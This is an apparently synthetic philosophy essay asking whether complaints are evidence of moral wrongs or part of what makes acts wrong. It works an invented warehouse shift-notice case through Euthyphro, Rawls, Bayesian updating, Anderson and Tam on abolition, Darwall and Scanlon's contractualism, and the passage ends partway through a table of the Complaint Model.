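# Complaints and wrongness: whether a complaint is evidence of a wrong or part of what makes it wrong

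## The two claims about complaints and the distinctions they need

In moral philosophy, a complaint is an objection that someone makes, or could make, to how other people treat them. Some philosophers treat a complaint as evidence of a wrong that exists whether or not anyone points it out. Others, chiefly contractualists, hold that an act is wrong at least partly because somebody has a good enough objection to it. The two views are easy to confuse because people who are wronged usually have something to complain about.

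In an invented case, a warehouse posts its shifts at four in the afternoon for the following day. Some workers complain to the manager, first in person and then in a petition, that they cannot arrange childcare or keep medical appointments at such short notice. The manager answers that orders arrive unpredictably, and that a week's notice would mean paying people to stand idle on some days and turning work away on others. Other workers do not sign the petition. A few of them like the arrangement, and the rest have not told anyone what they think.

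The petition might show that the one-day rule is wrong. On this evidential view, complaints are evidence of wrongs that exist whether or not anyone complains. A doctor can similarly use a thermometer to detect a fever that the patient would have even if the thermometer were broken. Alternatively, the rule might be wrong because the workers can object to it. On this constitutive view, being open to complaint is at least part of what makes an act wrong, much as winning the vote count makes a candidate mayor.

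### Which explains which

We can't decide between the two views by observation alone. Suppose that every wrongful rule in the warehouse drew a petition and that no acceptable rule did. We still wouldn't know whether the rules drew petitions because they were wrong, or whether the petitions made them wrong. Philosophers call this the Euthyphro question, after the dialogue in which Plato raised it about holiness.

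In *Euthyphro* (Benjamin Jowett's translation, Project Gutenberg), Socrates talks to a man who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a serf and who claims to know what holiness is. They consider defining the holy as what the gods love. But the gods quarrel, and one act may please some of them and offend others, so Socrates amends the definition to what all the gods love. He then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

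Socrates starts from a point about ordinary verbs. A parcel is in the state of being carried because somebody carries it, not the other way round. In the same way, a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. Euthyphro now grants that the gods love the holy because it is holy. If "holy" and "dear to the gods" named the same thing, we could swap the words. But doing so produces two claims that Euthyphro has already rejected: that the gods love what is dear to them because it is dear to them, and that the holy is holy because they love it. So holiness and being dear to the gods must differ, and Euthyphro has offered "an attribute only, and not the essence".

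The conclusion is compatible with the gods' loving all holy things and nothing else, so even a perfect match between petitions and wrongs would settle little. The argument also depends heavily on Euthyphro's concession that the gods love holy things because they are holy. A defender of the constitutive view should refuse the parallel concession. If the workers object to the one-day rule because it is wrong, the wrongness comes first and their objection can at most report it. But a worker who signs the petition is more likely to mention a child whom nobody can collect from school, and she needs no concept of wrongness to state that reason. The burden can then explain the objection, and the objection can explain the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives a similar reply on the contractualist's behalf, that "because it is wrong" cannot be someone's ground for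 rejecting a principle, since wrongness is not something that happens to an individual. Critics doubt that the objection adds anything to the explanation, and would explain the wrong directly by the burden.

McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, distinguish two things a contractualist might mean by saying that an act is wrong "because" it is open to objection, both of them constitutive. The first is that being open to objection grounds the act's wrongness, roughly as the thickness of ice grounds its being safe to walk on. These are two facts, and the second holds in virtue of the first. The other reading, which they take from the philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake, is that "this is wrong" and "principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid this" report the same fact, as "it is noon" and "it is twelve o'clock" do. McNaughton and Rawling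 remark that the grounding reading is perhaps open to a Euthyphro objection, but they don't pursue the point. On the same-fact reading, there is no question of which fact comes first, because there is only one, though one can still doubt that the two sentences report the same fact.

Constitutive views of complaints are related to metaethical constructivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* defines as the view that normative truths, if there are any, do not rest on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* uses the Euthyphro question to distinguish constructivism, in its broadest form, from other views. A constitutive view of complaints can be narrower because it concerns only wrongness. Someone who accepts it may still think that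 the reasons behind a complaint, such as the worker's reason to want her child collected, do not depend on anyone's agreement.

### Actual and reasonable complaints

So far, "complaint" has covered both the petition on the manager's desk and an objection that someone could make. An actual complaint is an objection that a real person makes, in words or by protest, to how they are treated. A reasonable complaint is an objection that a person in a given position would have sufficient reason to make, whether or not anyone makes it. Either can occur without the other. A father who keeps quiet about the one-day rule for fear of losing hours may have a reasonable complaint without making an actual one. A man who signs the petition because he misread the rota and took someone else's night shift for his own has made an actual complaint but has no reasonable one.

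People can reasonably complain even when they have not lost income or comfort. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) considers a society that closes certain positions to some groups, where even the excluded benefit from the work of those who hold the positions. He thinks the excluded would still be justified in complaining, because they miss the self-realization that comes from performing social duties with skill. If he is right, a manager could not answer the warehouse petition merely by showing that the one-day rule keeps wages up.

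T. M. Scanlon, the Harvard philosopher whose contractualism is the best-known constitutive view, denies that "reasonable" has moral content. If it did, the view would explain wrong acts as those to which people have morally justified objections, which is close to explaining wrongness in terms of wrongness. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, uses the word for whatever a person has sufficient reason to do, given a range of considerations that the context specifies. For example, calling someone unreasonable for refusing to believe what the available evidence clearly supports is a criticism, but not a moral one. He allows that moral assumptions enter elsewhere, for instance in the requirement to treat similar reasons of different people as equally important.

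With both distinctions in hand, one can take three positions on the warehouse.

| Position | What makes the one-day rule wrong, if it is wrong | What the petition does |
|---|---|---|
| Actual complaints as evidence | Something other than anyone's having an objection, such as suffering or the breach of a right | Gives the manager grounds for thinking the rule wrong |
| Actual complaints as constitutive | The workers' objecting, or the outcome of a real discussion of their objection | Helps to make the rule wrong |
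| Reasonable complaints as constitutive | Somebody's having sufficient reason to object, given the reasons of everyone else | May bring to light a reason that existed before anyone signed |

A utilitarian will naturally treat actual complaints as evidence of a wrong. On this theory, an act is wrong solely and directly because of the suffering it causes, and complaints are useful because people tend to know when they are suffering.

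The view that actual complaints constitute wrongs is harder to find on its own, and writers easily mix it with the evidential view. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, William James (1891) says that ethics can have no final truth, any more than physics can, "until the last man has had his experience and said his say". The comparison with physics suggests that what people say is evidence about something that does not depend on their saying it. But James had just claimed that we all help to determine the content of ethical philosophy by what we contribute to moral life, which is a claim about what makes ethical truths true.

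Scanlon's theory belongs in the last row of the table. On it, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. The word "could" matters because the test does not depend on anyone actually objecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that the theory does not imply that gratuitously causing suffering is acceptable until a victim speaks up, or if no victim ever does. Scanlon somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. In his view, morality rests on facts about the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles.

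This makes the third position closer to the evidential view than the shared label "constitutive" suggests. Someone who accepts it can agree that signing the petition doesn't change whether the one-day rule is wrong, and that the petition is good evidence. They disagree with the utilitarian about what it is evidence of. The utilitarian takes it as evidence of suffering and holds that the workers' standing to object adds nothing to the wrong. Scanlon takes it as evidence that the workers have a reason to reject the principle behind the rule. If that reason is sufficient once everyone else's reasons are considered, having it is part of what the wrong consists in. Actual complaints also serve as requests for an answer in his account. He writes that if a person complains about treatment that passes the test, one can tell her that its justification took her reasons as seriously as anyone else's.

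Combining the two distinctions in every possible way gives a fourth position, that reasonable complaints are only a sign of wrongness. This is best treated as a variant of the evidential view. Critics of contractualism tend to hold it. They may accept that every wrong act is open to a reasonable complaint but deny that this is why it is wrong.

### Procedures that find the right answer and procedures that make it

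Suppose the manager responds to the petition by calling a meeting that will decide, after everyone has had a chance to speak, whether to keep the one-day rule. What would make its decision right? Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure, which help separate the possible answers.

Rawls's example of a perfect procedure is dividing a cake, on the assumption that equal slices are fair. If the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece, they will cut equally to get as large a slice as possible. Anyone can state the standard of fairness before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls thought such procedures rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

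A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure. It too has an independent standard, since the court ought to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no feasible set of rules guarantees that result. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man through bad luck, an injustice for which nobody is at fault.

With a pure procedure, there is no independent standard, and the result is right only because the procedure produced it. Rawls illustrates this with a series of fair bets, which people enter voluntarily, without cheating, and with an expected gain of zero. Two people who stake £10 each on a coin toss make such a bet, since each expects ½ × £10 − ½ × £10 = £0. If one of them is £40 ahead after ten tosses, that distribution is fair, as any other result of the tosses would have been. But they must actually have tossed the coin. A man who takes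 £40 without betting cannot defend himself by saying that he might have won it, because fair bets could have produced almost any distribution of money.

On the evidential view, the warehouse meeting resembles a trial. There is a fact about whether the one-day rule is wrong, and the meeting is a way of finding it out, but even a well-run meeting can reach the wrong answer. If actual complaints, or actual discussion of them, constitute wrongness, the meeting is more like the betting. Its outcome is right because the meeting reached it, and a manager who never called one could not justify the rule by claiming that the workers would have agreed to it. The outcome is then right only if the procedure meets certain conditions, just as the result of the betting is fair only if nobody cheats. A vote that the workers took under threat of dismissal would not settle whether the rule is wrong. Rawls similarly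 thinks that a pure procedure can settle how to distribute goods in a society only if the background institutions are just.

The view that reasonable complaints constitute wrongness does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. On this view, whether the one-day rule is wrong does not depend on anyone holding the meeting, so the meeting is not a pure procedure in Rawls's sense. But the view also has no standard of wrongness independent of what people have reason to object to. In practice, a contractualist manager would run the meeting like a trial, as a fallible way to discover who has which reasons and how strong they are.

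*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) applies Rawls's distinctions about justice to moral change. It examines the idea that following the right method of inquiry might itself make a change progressive, whereas most writers on moral progress treat a good method as a means to progress. Its test case is the philosopher Philip Kitcher's method, in which informed and mutually sympathetic people discuss the problems that some of them raise. The idea is attractive because nobody would need to know the ultimate goals of morality in order to make progress. In the warehouse, the manager could stop looking for a correct length of notice and concentrate on running a fair meeting. An obvious objection is that progress seems to mean getting closer to a goal, so a method can only be better or worse at reaching it. Another drawback is that once a meeting had met every condition, nobody could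 say that it reached the wrong result, except by finding a fault in how it went or by holding another meeting.

The choice among the three positions matters in practice because they have different implications when nobody complains and when a complaint is mistaken. If actual complaints alone make a rule wrong, then the one-day rule is not wrong if nobody in the warehouse complains, and a petition based on a misread rota makes it wrong. Neither conclusion follows from the other two positions.

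## How a complaint serves as evidence that something is wrong

The warehouse manager must decide how much the petition should change his opinion of the one-day rule. This is true whether he is a utilitarian or a contractualist, since both can treat a petition as evidence.

He first has to work out what the workers object to, in this case that they can't arrange childcare or see a doctor. Then he has to ask why they would say so. The obvious explanation is that it is true, but some might have signed to please a friend or to gain an advantage in the next pay round. If he decides that the burden is real, he still has to compare it with the burdens of the alternatives, such as the idle days that a week's notice would bring. He can judge the rule only after making that comparison. If he decides against the rule, he may also want to revise the thinking that led him to approve it.

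The least contentious thing he can learn from the petition is that the rule imposes a burden he hadn't noticed. The workers know their own mornings better than he does, and he can take their word about the burden without adopting any of their moral opinions.

The petition can also be evidence that his judgement is biased. Suppose he had approved the rule because the staff seemed content and he wouldn't mind short notice himself. When forty people tell him they do mind, he learns that a judgement he thought was impartial favoured the employer. That should make him less confident in his other judgements about the staff, including those the petition doesn't mention.

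Finally, the workers may say outright that the rule is wrong, and the manager can treat this as testimony on the moral question. It is usually weaker evidence than their testimony about childcare, because they have a stake in the answer and haven't seen the order book. But the manager has a stake in the answer too, and he has never had to collect a child from school on a day's notice.

### How much a complaint should change a belief

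Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the revision should be. Let W stand for the claim that the rule is wrong and C for the workers' complaining, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(W | C) = P(C | W) × P(W) ÷ [P(C | W) × P(W) + P(C | not W) × P(not W)]

Suppose that before the petition arrived the manager thought it 0.2 probable that the rule was wrong. Suppose also that workers complain with probability 0.6 if a rule is wrong and 0.1 if it is not. Then the petition should raise his probability to

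0.6 × 0.2 ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6.

Out of 100 such warehouses, 20 have a wrong rule, and workers complain in 12 of them. The other 80 have an acceptable rule, and workers complain in 8 of those. So workers complain in 20 warehouses, and the rule is wrong in 12 of them.

The most important figure here is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a complaint is if the rule is wrong than if it is not. In this case it is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. The manager started with odds of 1 to 4 that the rule was wrong. Multiplying those odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is again a probability of 0.6. Whether that is high enough to justify changing the rule depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

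A complaint can be rare and still be strong evidence. If workers who complain risk losing hours, the two probabilities might fall to 0.06 and 0.01, but the ratio is still 6. If the risk mostly deters people with trivial grievances, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.02. The ratio is then 15, and a complaint takes the manager from 0.2 to about 0.79. On the other hand, if the staff complain about good and bad rules equally often, the ratio is 1 and he learns nothing from hearing another complaint. (Silence is also evidence, in the opposite direction, whenever the ratio is above 1.)

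The manager has to choose the numbers he puts into the formula, so his bias can distort a calculation that might have corrected it. If he believes that workers grumble about everything, he may put the probability of a complaint about an acceptable rule at 0.5. The ratio then drops to 1.2, and the petition moves him only from 0.2 to about 0.23.

### Why forty signatures are not forty pieces of evidence

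A second complaint with a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise the odds that the rule is wrong from 6:4 to 36:4, a probability of 0.9. A third would raise the probability to about 0.98. But this multiplication is valid only if the complaints are independent, meaning that once we fix whether the rule is wrong, one worker's complaining doesn't change the probability that another complains.

Petitions rarely meet that condition. If the second worker signs whatever her friend signs, her signature has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.6. More realistically, the first complaint might encourage her to speak, so she complains with probability 0.8 if the rule is wrong and 0.4 if it is not. Her complaint then has a ratio of 2 and raises the probability to 0.75, whereas an independent complaint would have raised it to 0.9.

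Complaints can depend on each other even when nobody copies anybody. If ten workers misread the same rota, their complaints all rest on the same mistake. And if complaints bear on the rule only by revealing a burden, there is a limit to what they can show, however many there are. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a burden as heavy as the workers describe would make the rule wrong, given the disadvantages of a week's notice for everyone else. A thousand signatures could make him certain of the burden, but could not raise the probability that the rule is wrong above 0.7. To go higher, he would need an argument about how to weigh the burden, or some reason to trust the workers' moral judgement as well as their reports.

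### Anderson on power and contention

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied the role of complaints in the abolition of slavery, a case where hardly anyone now doubts which side was right. She argues that power over others biases moral judgement, and that the powerful will not correct their judgement until people without power contest it. The philosopher Agnes Tam sets out this account in detail, then criticises it, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*.

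According to Anderson, people who can enforce their demands find it very hard to distinguish what they want from what is right. They often keep the correct principle but distort the facts so that it no longer seems to apply. For example, the French Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet accepted that slavery violated human rights but wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that the colonies would collapse. He also imagined that their former masters, whose murders and robberies he acknowledged, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast interview, Anderson compares this with his feminism. He thought women should have equal rights immediately because society was violating their rights. He accepted that slaves' rights were being violated too, but was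 willing to make most of them wait decades for freedom.

Condorcet could reply that he expected violence in one case but not the other. But he had only imagined the violence, and he lived far from anyone who could have told him otherwise.

Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, contends that traditional moral arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, did little to counter American slavery. A slaveholder who believed his slaves were content could ask how he would want to be treated in their place and come away reassured. Defenders of slavery argued at length that slaves were happier than northern wage workers, whom employers would dismiss when the price of cotton fell.

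Smyth's *A genealogy of emancipatory values* (2020) gives some independent support for doubting that philosophers' arguments drive moral change. Smyth warns against explaining such change by the history of ideas, and notes that Sweden abolished torture in 1734 and Prussia in 1740, before the 1764 treatise by Cesare Beccaria that historians often credit with helping to end judicial torture. Beccaria himself mentions both abolitions.

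Anderson thinks the slaves' conduct was much better evidence than the debates. Slaves steadily escaped north, but there was no stream of free workers going south to become slaves. In Bayesian terms, this pattern would be very improbable if slaves were better off than free workers, and to be expected if they were worse off. Slaveholders could dismiss what slaves said about their lives as ignorance or malice, but it was harder to dismiss their escapes, given what they risked by running away.

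Anderson uses "contention" for the range of practices in which people complain about the rules imposed on them, demand changes to those rules, and disrupt their ordinary operation. Slaves broke tools, left plantations without passes and fought back against violent masters. In the French Caribbean and the American South, the authorities responded to such unrest by granting some rights, including free Saturday afternoons and the right to lodge formal complaints about a master's abuses. Contention makes a burden vivid, and Anderson thinks it also gets people to consider reasons they could otherwise ignore. In her example from the civil rights movement, southern defenders of segregation were happy to keep talking indefinitely because the talks changed nothing. They began to negotiate seriously when boycotts, strikes and marches interrupted business.

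One worry is that this confuses evidence with pressure. A boycott makes a rule more expensive to keep whether or not the rule is wrong. Anderson says that northern businesses pressed their southern branches to desegregate partly because televised violence was bad for trade, and a firm can do that without revising any moral belief. Her answer is that disruption removes an obstacle to learning, because powerful people don't listen to reasons from below while they can still enforce what they want. But removing that obstacle would help bad reasons get heard as well as good ones. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), Anderson accepts that social movements do not by themselves lead to moral knowledge. She suggests asking whether a movement corrects the biases of the powerful, and compares such corrections to placebo-controlled trials, which make a result more trustworthy without guaranteeing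 that it is true. Her method is therefore closer to Rawls's example of a criminal trial, which can be fair and still reach the wrong verdict, than to his example of fair bets.

For Anderson, the number of people who complain is less straightforwardly a matter of evidence. She says that one or two people who dislike slavery don't show that it is wrong, but that hundreds of thousands who organise against it are very strong evidence that we cannot "will together" a society that includes it. Organisers persuade people to sign, so the signatures are not independent and would count for much less under the rule for combining complaints. Anderson can resist some of this discount because she is a contractualist in a broad sense and thinks that what people can accept is partly an empirical question. On her view, a mass refusal comes close to being an instance of what makes slavery wrong. But slaveholders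 also refused, in large numbers, to accept abolition. To count the slaves' refusal and discount the slaveholders', she needs to say whose refusal is reasonable, or at least whose comes from a biased position, and she can't settle that by counting people.

### Complaints as demands for an answer

So far the manager has treated the petition only as evidence, like a reading on a gauge. Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), argues that this leaves out something essential to a complaint. In his example, someone is standing on your foot. You could try to make him see that you are in pain and that it would be better if the pain stopped. A bystander could give him the same reason. If you instead demand that he get off, you claim the authority to make that demand and treat him as answerable to you if he refuses.

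Such demands give what Darwall calls "second-personal" reasons. By his definition, quoted in *Moral Obligation* (Schaab 2022), the validity of these reasons depends on relations of authority and accountability between persons, and therefore on whether one person can address the reason to another. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second Person Standpoint* illustrates the idea with a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, the private's reason to obey doesn't depend on the value of push-ups. A private who refuses makes a mistake and also, in some sense, wrongs the sergeant.

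If the warehouse manager had learned about the childcare problem from absence records instead of from the petition, his probability that the rule is wrong might have risen to the same 0.6. But the workers who signed the petition have also asked him for something, and he doesn't answer them by revising his estimate and saying nothing. Even if he has good reasons to keep the rule, he owes the workers an explanation of those reasons.

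Many white abolitionists concluded from evidence of cruelty and deprivation that whites should pity and protect the slaves. On Anderson's account, black abolitionists corrected them by demanding freedom, dignity and full political and legal rights. The white abolitionists had evidence of suffering, but they had not recognised the slaves as people with the authority to make claims on them. Slaves who freed themselves or served in war also gave whites evidence of their competence, which undermined the excuse that slaves weren't ready for freedom.

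A defender of the evidential view can accept all of this. The petition can be evidence about the rule and also a request that deserves a reply, and the duty to reply doesn't show that the workers' objection makes the rule wrong. Darwall goes further, since he grounds moral obligations in what people can legitimately demand of one another. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that Darwall's position contains a kind of paradox, because he holds both that a demand gives people reasons they would not otherwise have had and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. If your demand creates the man's obligation to get off your foot, then he may stand on it while you are asleep. But if he was already obliged to get off, your demand seems only to remind him.

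The definition that Schaab quotes requires only that someone could address the reason, so an obligation can exist before anyone makes a demand. Even when you're asleep, you have the authority to demand that people keep off your feet. On this reading, the obligation depends on your standing to complain, much as Scanlon thinks it depends on a reasonable complaint. If you wake up and demand that a man get off your foot, you hold him to account for an obligation he already had, and if he ignores you, he commits a second wrong.

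### Whether complaints changed minds in Britain

Tam agrees with Anderson that the British abolition of the slave trade was moral progress and that a social movement was crucial to it. But she denies that the movement worked by letting oppressed people correct the moral beliefs of their oppressors.

Part of Tam's case concerns who joined the British campaign against the slave trade. Campaigners founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787, and Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807. Most of the people who ran the campaign, signed its petitions and boycotted sugar and rum were white Britons. Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, both former slaves, helped to form a group called the Sons of Africa, but black abolitionists were a small minority. Cugoano also wrote as an African and wanted to abolish slavery itself, which was more than the movement asked for. Tam considers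 the reply that slave revolts across the empire had won over some of the sailors and slaveholders who later became activists. She answers that slaves have rebelled throughout history, so their rebellions alone cannot explain a breakthrough in those twenty years.

She also argues that the British public already knew that slavery was wrong. The trade's defenders mostly talked about commerce and avoided claiming that Africans were unfit for freedom. Anderson's leading example of a changed mind is John Newton, a religious man who had captained slave ships. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises Anderson's lecture on the subject, he looked back on his past with horror only once abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began, though she admits that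 this is contentious. He published a pamphlet in 1788, but he could have changed his mind before he said so in public.

Tam thinks the obstacle was a social norm. She follows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who holds that the members of a group jointly commit themselves to a norm and then owe it to each other to comply, whatever its merits. Many parents in imperial China knew that binding their daughters' feet was cruel, but did it because other families expected it. Some American restaurants and hotels lost profits by turning black customers away, and later lobbied for the law that banned this. Giving people moral reasons won't free them from such a norm if they already have those reasons. They need what Tam calls "We"-reasons, which members of a group give each other about what the group stands for. British abolitionists gave such reasons when they called slavery a "national sin" and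 described the planters as colonials. They also publicised a court ruling by Lord Mansfield, which the public took to mean that slavery was a corruption of English law.

If Tam is right, a petition with many signatures could move a Briton without teaching him anything about slavery, by giving him evidence that other Britons no longer expected him to support the trade. Anderson could then no longer use British abolition as an example of complaints correcting a moral belief. But this wouldn't show that complaints are poor evidence of wrongs, because people can have excellent evidence for a belief and still not act on it.

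Tam's claim that the public already knew better is open to doubt, partly because of her own evidence. She quotes Robert Bisset, a Scottish writer of the time, who said that the whole nation had agreed that Africans might be property and that even zealous defenders of English liberty had never questioned whether this was just. Tam takes this as a sign of how strongly the norm bound people, but it looks at least as much like a description of people who were mistaken about slavery. Anderson says that three hundred years ago very few people thought slavery wrong.

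Anderson and Tam are closer on the remedy. Anderson grants that persuading most individuals won't end a practice sustained by shared expectations. Tam grants that Mansfield would not have ruled as he did without the slaves' resistance, and that "We"-reasoning cannot begin in a group whose members are all ignorant of the wrong. Tam's argument shows that correcting moral beliefs isn't enough, but it doesn't show that British beliefs needed no correcting.

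### What a few cases can establish

Anderson has studied more than one country, although some readers object that she derives something like a law of history from very few cases, chiefly the end of American slavery. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) considers the experiments with free labour that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and argues that freed people shaped what freedom came to mean by contesting the terms of their work. Many of those who refused to work long hours were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families, as people who were their own bosses might, but whites took their refusal as proof that they weren't fit for freedom.

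However, like the signatures on the manager's desk, Anderson's cases aren't independent, so they support her generalisation less than the same number of unrelated cases would. She says herself that British abolitionists invented the methods that later movements copied, and that American feminism grew out of abolitionism. One of her examples also suggests that disruption isn't always necessary. She attributes much of the rapid change in attitudes to gay people to their coming out to relatives and colleagues who already trusted them.

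The evidence has a further gap, because in all these cases the rule people contested really was wrong. To know how strongly contention indicates a wrong, we would also need to know how often people mount similar campaigns against acceptable rules, just as the manager needed both the 0.6 and the 0.1. Anderson proposes judging each change by the process that produced it, which she says in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023) avoids begging the question in favour of the answer we already prefer. But this only helps if we can recognise a bias-correcting process without first knowing which side was right. Her remarks on the Tea Party, the American conservative movement, show that this can be difficult. She thought its members had a fair complaint about political favours for big business but were also in "a major epistemic bubble".

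Christopher Brown, a historian of abolition, raises a different problem. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, he finds that slaves periodically attacked slavery in many civilisations, but that no lasting and successful moral campaign against it arose before the British one. Anderson can reply that she takes contention to be necessary for such change and need not claim that it is sufficient. Brown's finding also counts only against her historical claim that resistance from below is what changes the minds of the powerful, and not against her claim that resistance is evidence of a wrong. Slaves who rebelled in antiquity gave their masters as good a reason to doubt slavery as the slaves who fled north gave theirs, even though the ancient masters ignored it.

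Even the weaker claim that contention is necessary must be restricted. Legislators have passed laws to protect young children and animals, although neither group organised a movement. Anderson's account is most plausible where the people who bear the burden can speak for themselves and the people who benefit from it have the power to ignore them.

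## How contractualism makes wrongness depend on reasonable rejection

Anderson needed a way to explain why the slaves' refusal to accept slavery was reasonable and the slaveholders' refusal to accept abolition was not. Scanlon's contractualism offers a test. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon considers sets of principles for regulating how people in general behave, and holds that an act is wrong if every set that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He imagines people who are informed, uncoerced, and looking for principles that others could not reasonably reject either.

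Under contractualism, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it.

### Running the test on the warehouse

We begin with a principle that would permit what the manager does, for example that employers may post shifts one day ahead whenever this is cheaper. For Scanlon, a principle is a claim that certain considerations, here the money the employer saves, are sufficient reason for acting in a certain way under certain conditions.

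People have reason to care about more than the effects of a single act, such as posting last Tuesday's rota. One late rota may mean a few phone calls for a worker, but she may lose her childminder after a year of them. Even in a week when the shifts suit her, she couldn't have promised her mother a lift to the hospital beforehand. Scanlon borrows Mill's word "security" for the kind of assurance she lacks, and thinks that everyone has strong reason to want it. The manager's burdens accumulate too, since a week's notice may be easy to give once but expensive to give all year.

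Next we list the reasons that people in each position would have for rejecting the principle. Scanlon calls these generic reasons, because anyone in the position would have them. Alm (2008), in *Contractualism, Reciprocity, Compensation*, gives the example of killing Bob. The killing is wrong because any victim, not just Bob, could reject a principle permitting it. In the warehouse, the positions include those of a worker with commitments outside work, a manager who answers for costs, and a customer waiting for an order. A worker who objects to the rule because she thinks four o'clock is unlucky has not given a generic reason.

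We then compare each person's objection to the one-day principle with each person's objection to the alternatives, such as a week's notice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a burden on me gives me no sufficient reason to reject a principle if every alternative would put a greater burden on somebody else. If I am reasonable, I withdraw my objection when I see this. (Nobody can withdraw a pain in the same way, which is one reason why contractualists prefer to compare reasons.)

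Suppose the worker's objection to one day's notice is stronger than anybody's objection to a week's notice. She can then reasonably reject the principle that permits short notice whenever it is cheaper. But the manager might propose a narrower principle that permits short notice only when half the staff are ill, and perhaps nobody could reasonably reject that one. Scanlon reasons about promises in much the same way. Promises would be worthless if we could break them whenever doing so would help a third party slightly more, but someone in desperate need could reasonably object if promises allowed no exceptions. We therefore have to judge how serious a need must be to justify breaking a promise, and Scanlon doubts that anyone can state the answer exactly in advance.

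### Which reasons count

In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, the philosopher Derek Parfit names two limits that Scanlon places on reasons for rejecting a principle. Under the Impersonalist Restriction, nobody may reject a principle on the ground that it would make the world go worse. A worker may object that the one-day rule keeps her from collecting her child, but not that it lowers the total happiness in the town.

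Scanlon accepts that outcomes can be better or worse in this impersonal way, and that an animal's pain gives us reason to relieve it. But he means his theory to cover only what we owe to each other, and he thinks impersonal reasons are not a form of concern for another person. Parfit replies that Scanlon can exclude the badness of outcomes by definition if "wrong" is only a technical term, but not if he also claims that acts that are wrong in this sense are therefore blameworthy and give the agent reason for remorse. Parfit would let impersonal reasons count, partly so that the theory can account for future people, who cannot complain.

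A personal reason need not concern well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. If the manager assigned night shifts by race, a worker could have a stronger objection than she would to a lottery, even if she lost the same amount of sleep, because the rule treats her race as a reason to burden her. According to Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Scanlon defended an objective measure of well-being in 1975, but by 1982 he had come to doubt that the concept could fill every role consequentialists give it. He turned instead to the grounds that people's interests give them for rejecting principles.

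Under the Individualist Restriction, someone who rejects a principle may appeal only to what it would mean for herself or for another individual, so forty workers cannot combine their objections into one large objection. Scanlon's best-known example is Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and will suffer an hour of severe pain unless the station interrupts a football match. A utilitarian would add up the viewers' enjoyment and, if enough people were watching, leave Jones where he is. Under the restriction, the size of the audience makes no difference, because Jones's objection is stronger than that of any single viewer, who would miss only part of a match.

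### The Complaint Model

From this alone, the manager can't tell how strong anybody's objection is. In *Should Losses Count?*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve describes a more definite reading of the theory, called the Complaint Model. On this model, a person can reasonably reject a distribution of well-being if her complaint against it is larger than anyone else's complaint against any alternative. Her complaint grows as her level of well-being under that distribution falls. It also grows with her loss, which is the gap between that level and the level she would have under the distribution best for her. If she already has her best available level, she has no complaint.

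Voorhoeve uses a case about a local council to explain why the model includes losses. The council can either improve a park for Bob or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea. If it improves the park, Ann's level is 49 and Bob's is 52. If it removes the wall, Ann's is 79 and Bob's is 48. A council that always favoured the worst-off position would choose the park, because the lower level would then be 49 rather than 48, even though Ann would miss out on 30 units so that Bob could gain 4.

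To calculate complaints, we need a way to combine people's levels of well-being with their losses. For illustration, Voorhoeve takes the moral value of a person's well-being to be its square root, so that an extra unit matters more to someone who is badly off. A person's complaint against an option is then the value of their best option minus the value of that option. Ann's complaint against the park is √79 − √49, or about 1.9, and Bob's complaint against removing the wall is √52 − √48, or about 0.3. Ann's is stronger, so the council should remove the wall. But if Bob's levels were 4 and 0 instead of 52 and 48, he would still lose 4 units, and his complaint would be √4 − √0 = 2, slightly stronger than Ann's.

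Now suppose that short notice would leave a worker, A, at a level of 20, the manager, B, at 90, and each of 100 customers at 80. Long notice would leave A at 60 and B at 70, and each customer would fall to 75 because some orders would arrive late.

| | Level with short notice | Level with long notice | Complaint against short notice | Complaint against long notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 20 | 60 | √60 − √20 ≈ 3.27 | 0 |
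| Manager B | 90 | 70 | 0 | √90 − √70 ≈ 1.12 |
| Each of 100 customers | 80 | 75 | 0 | √80 − √75 ≈ 0.28 |

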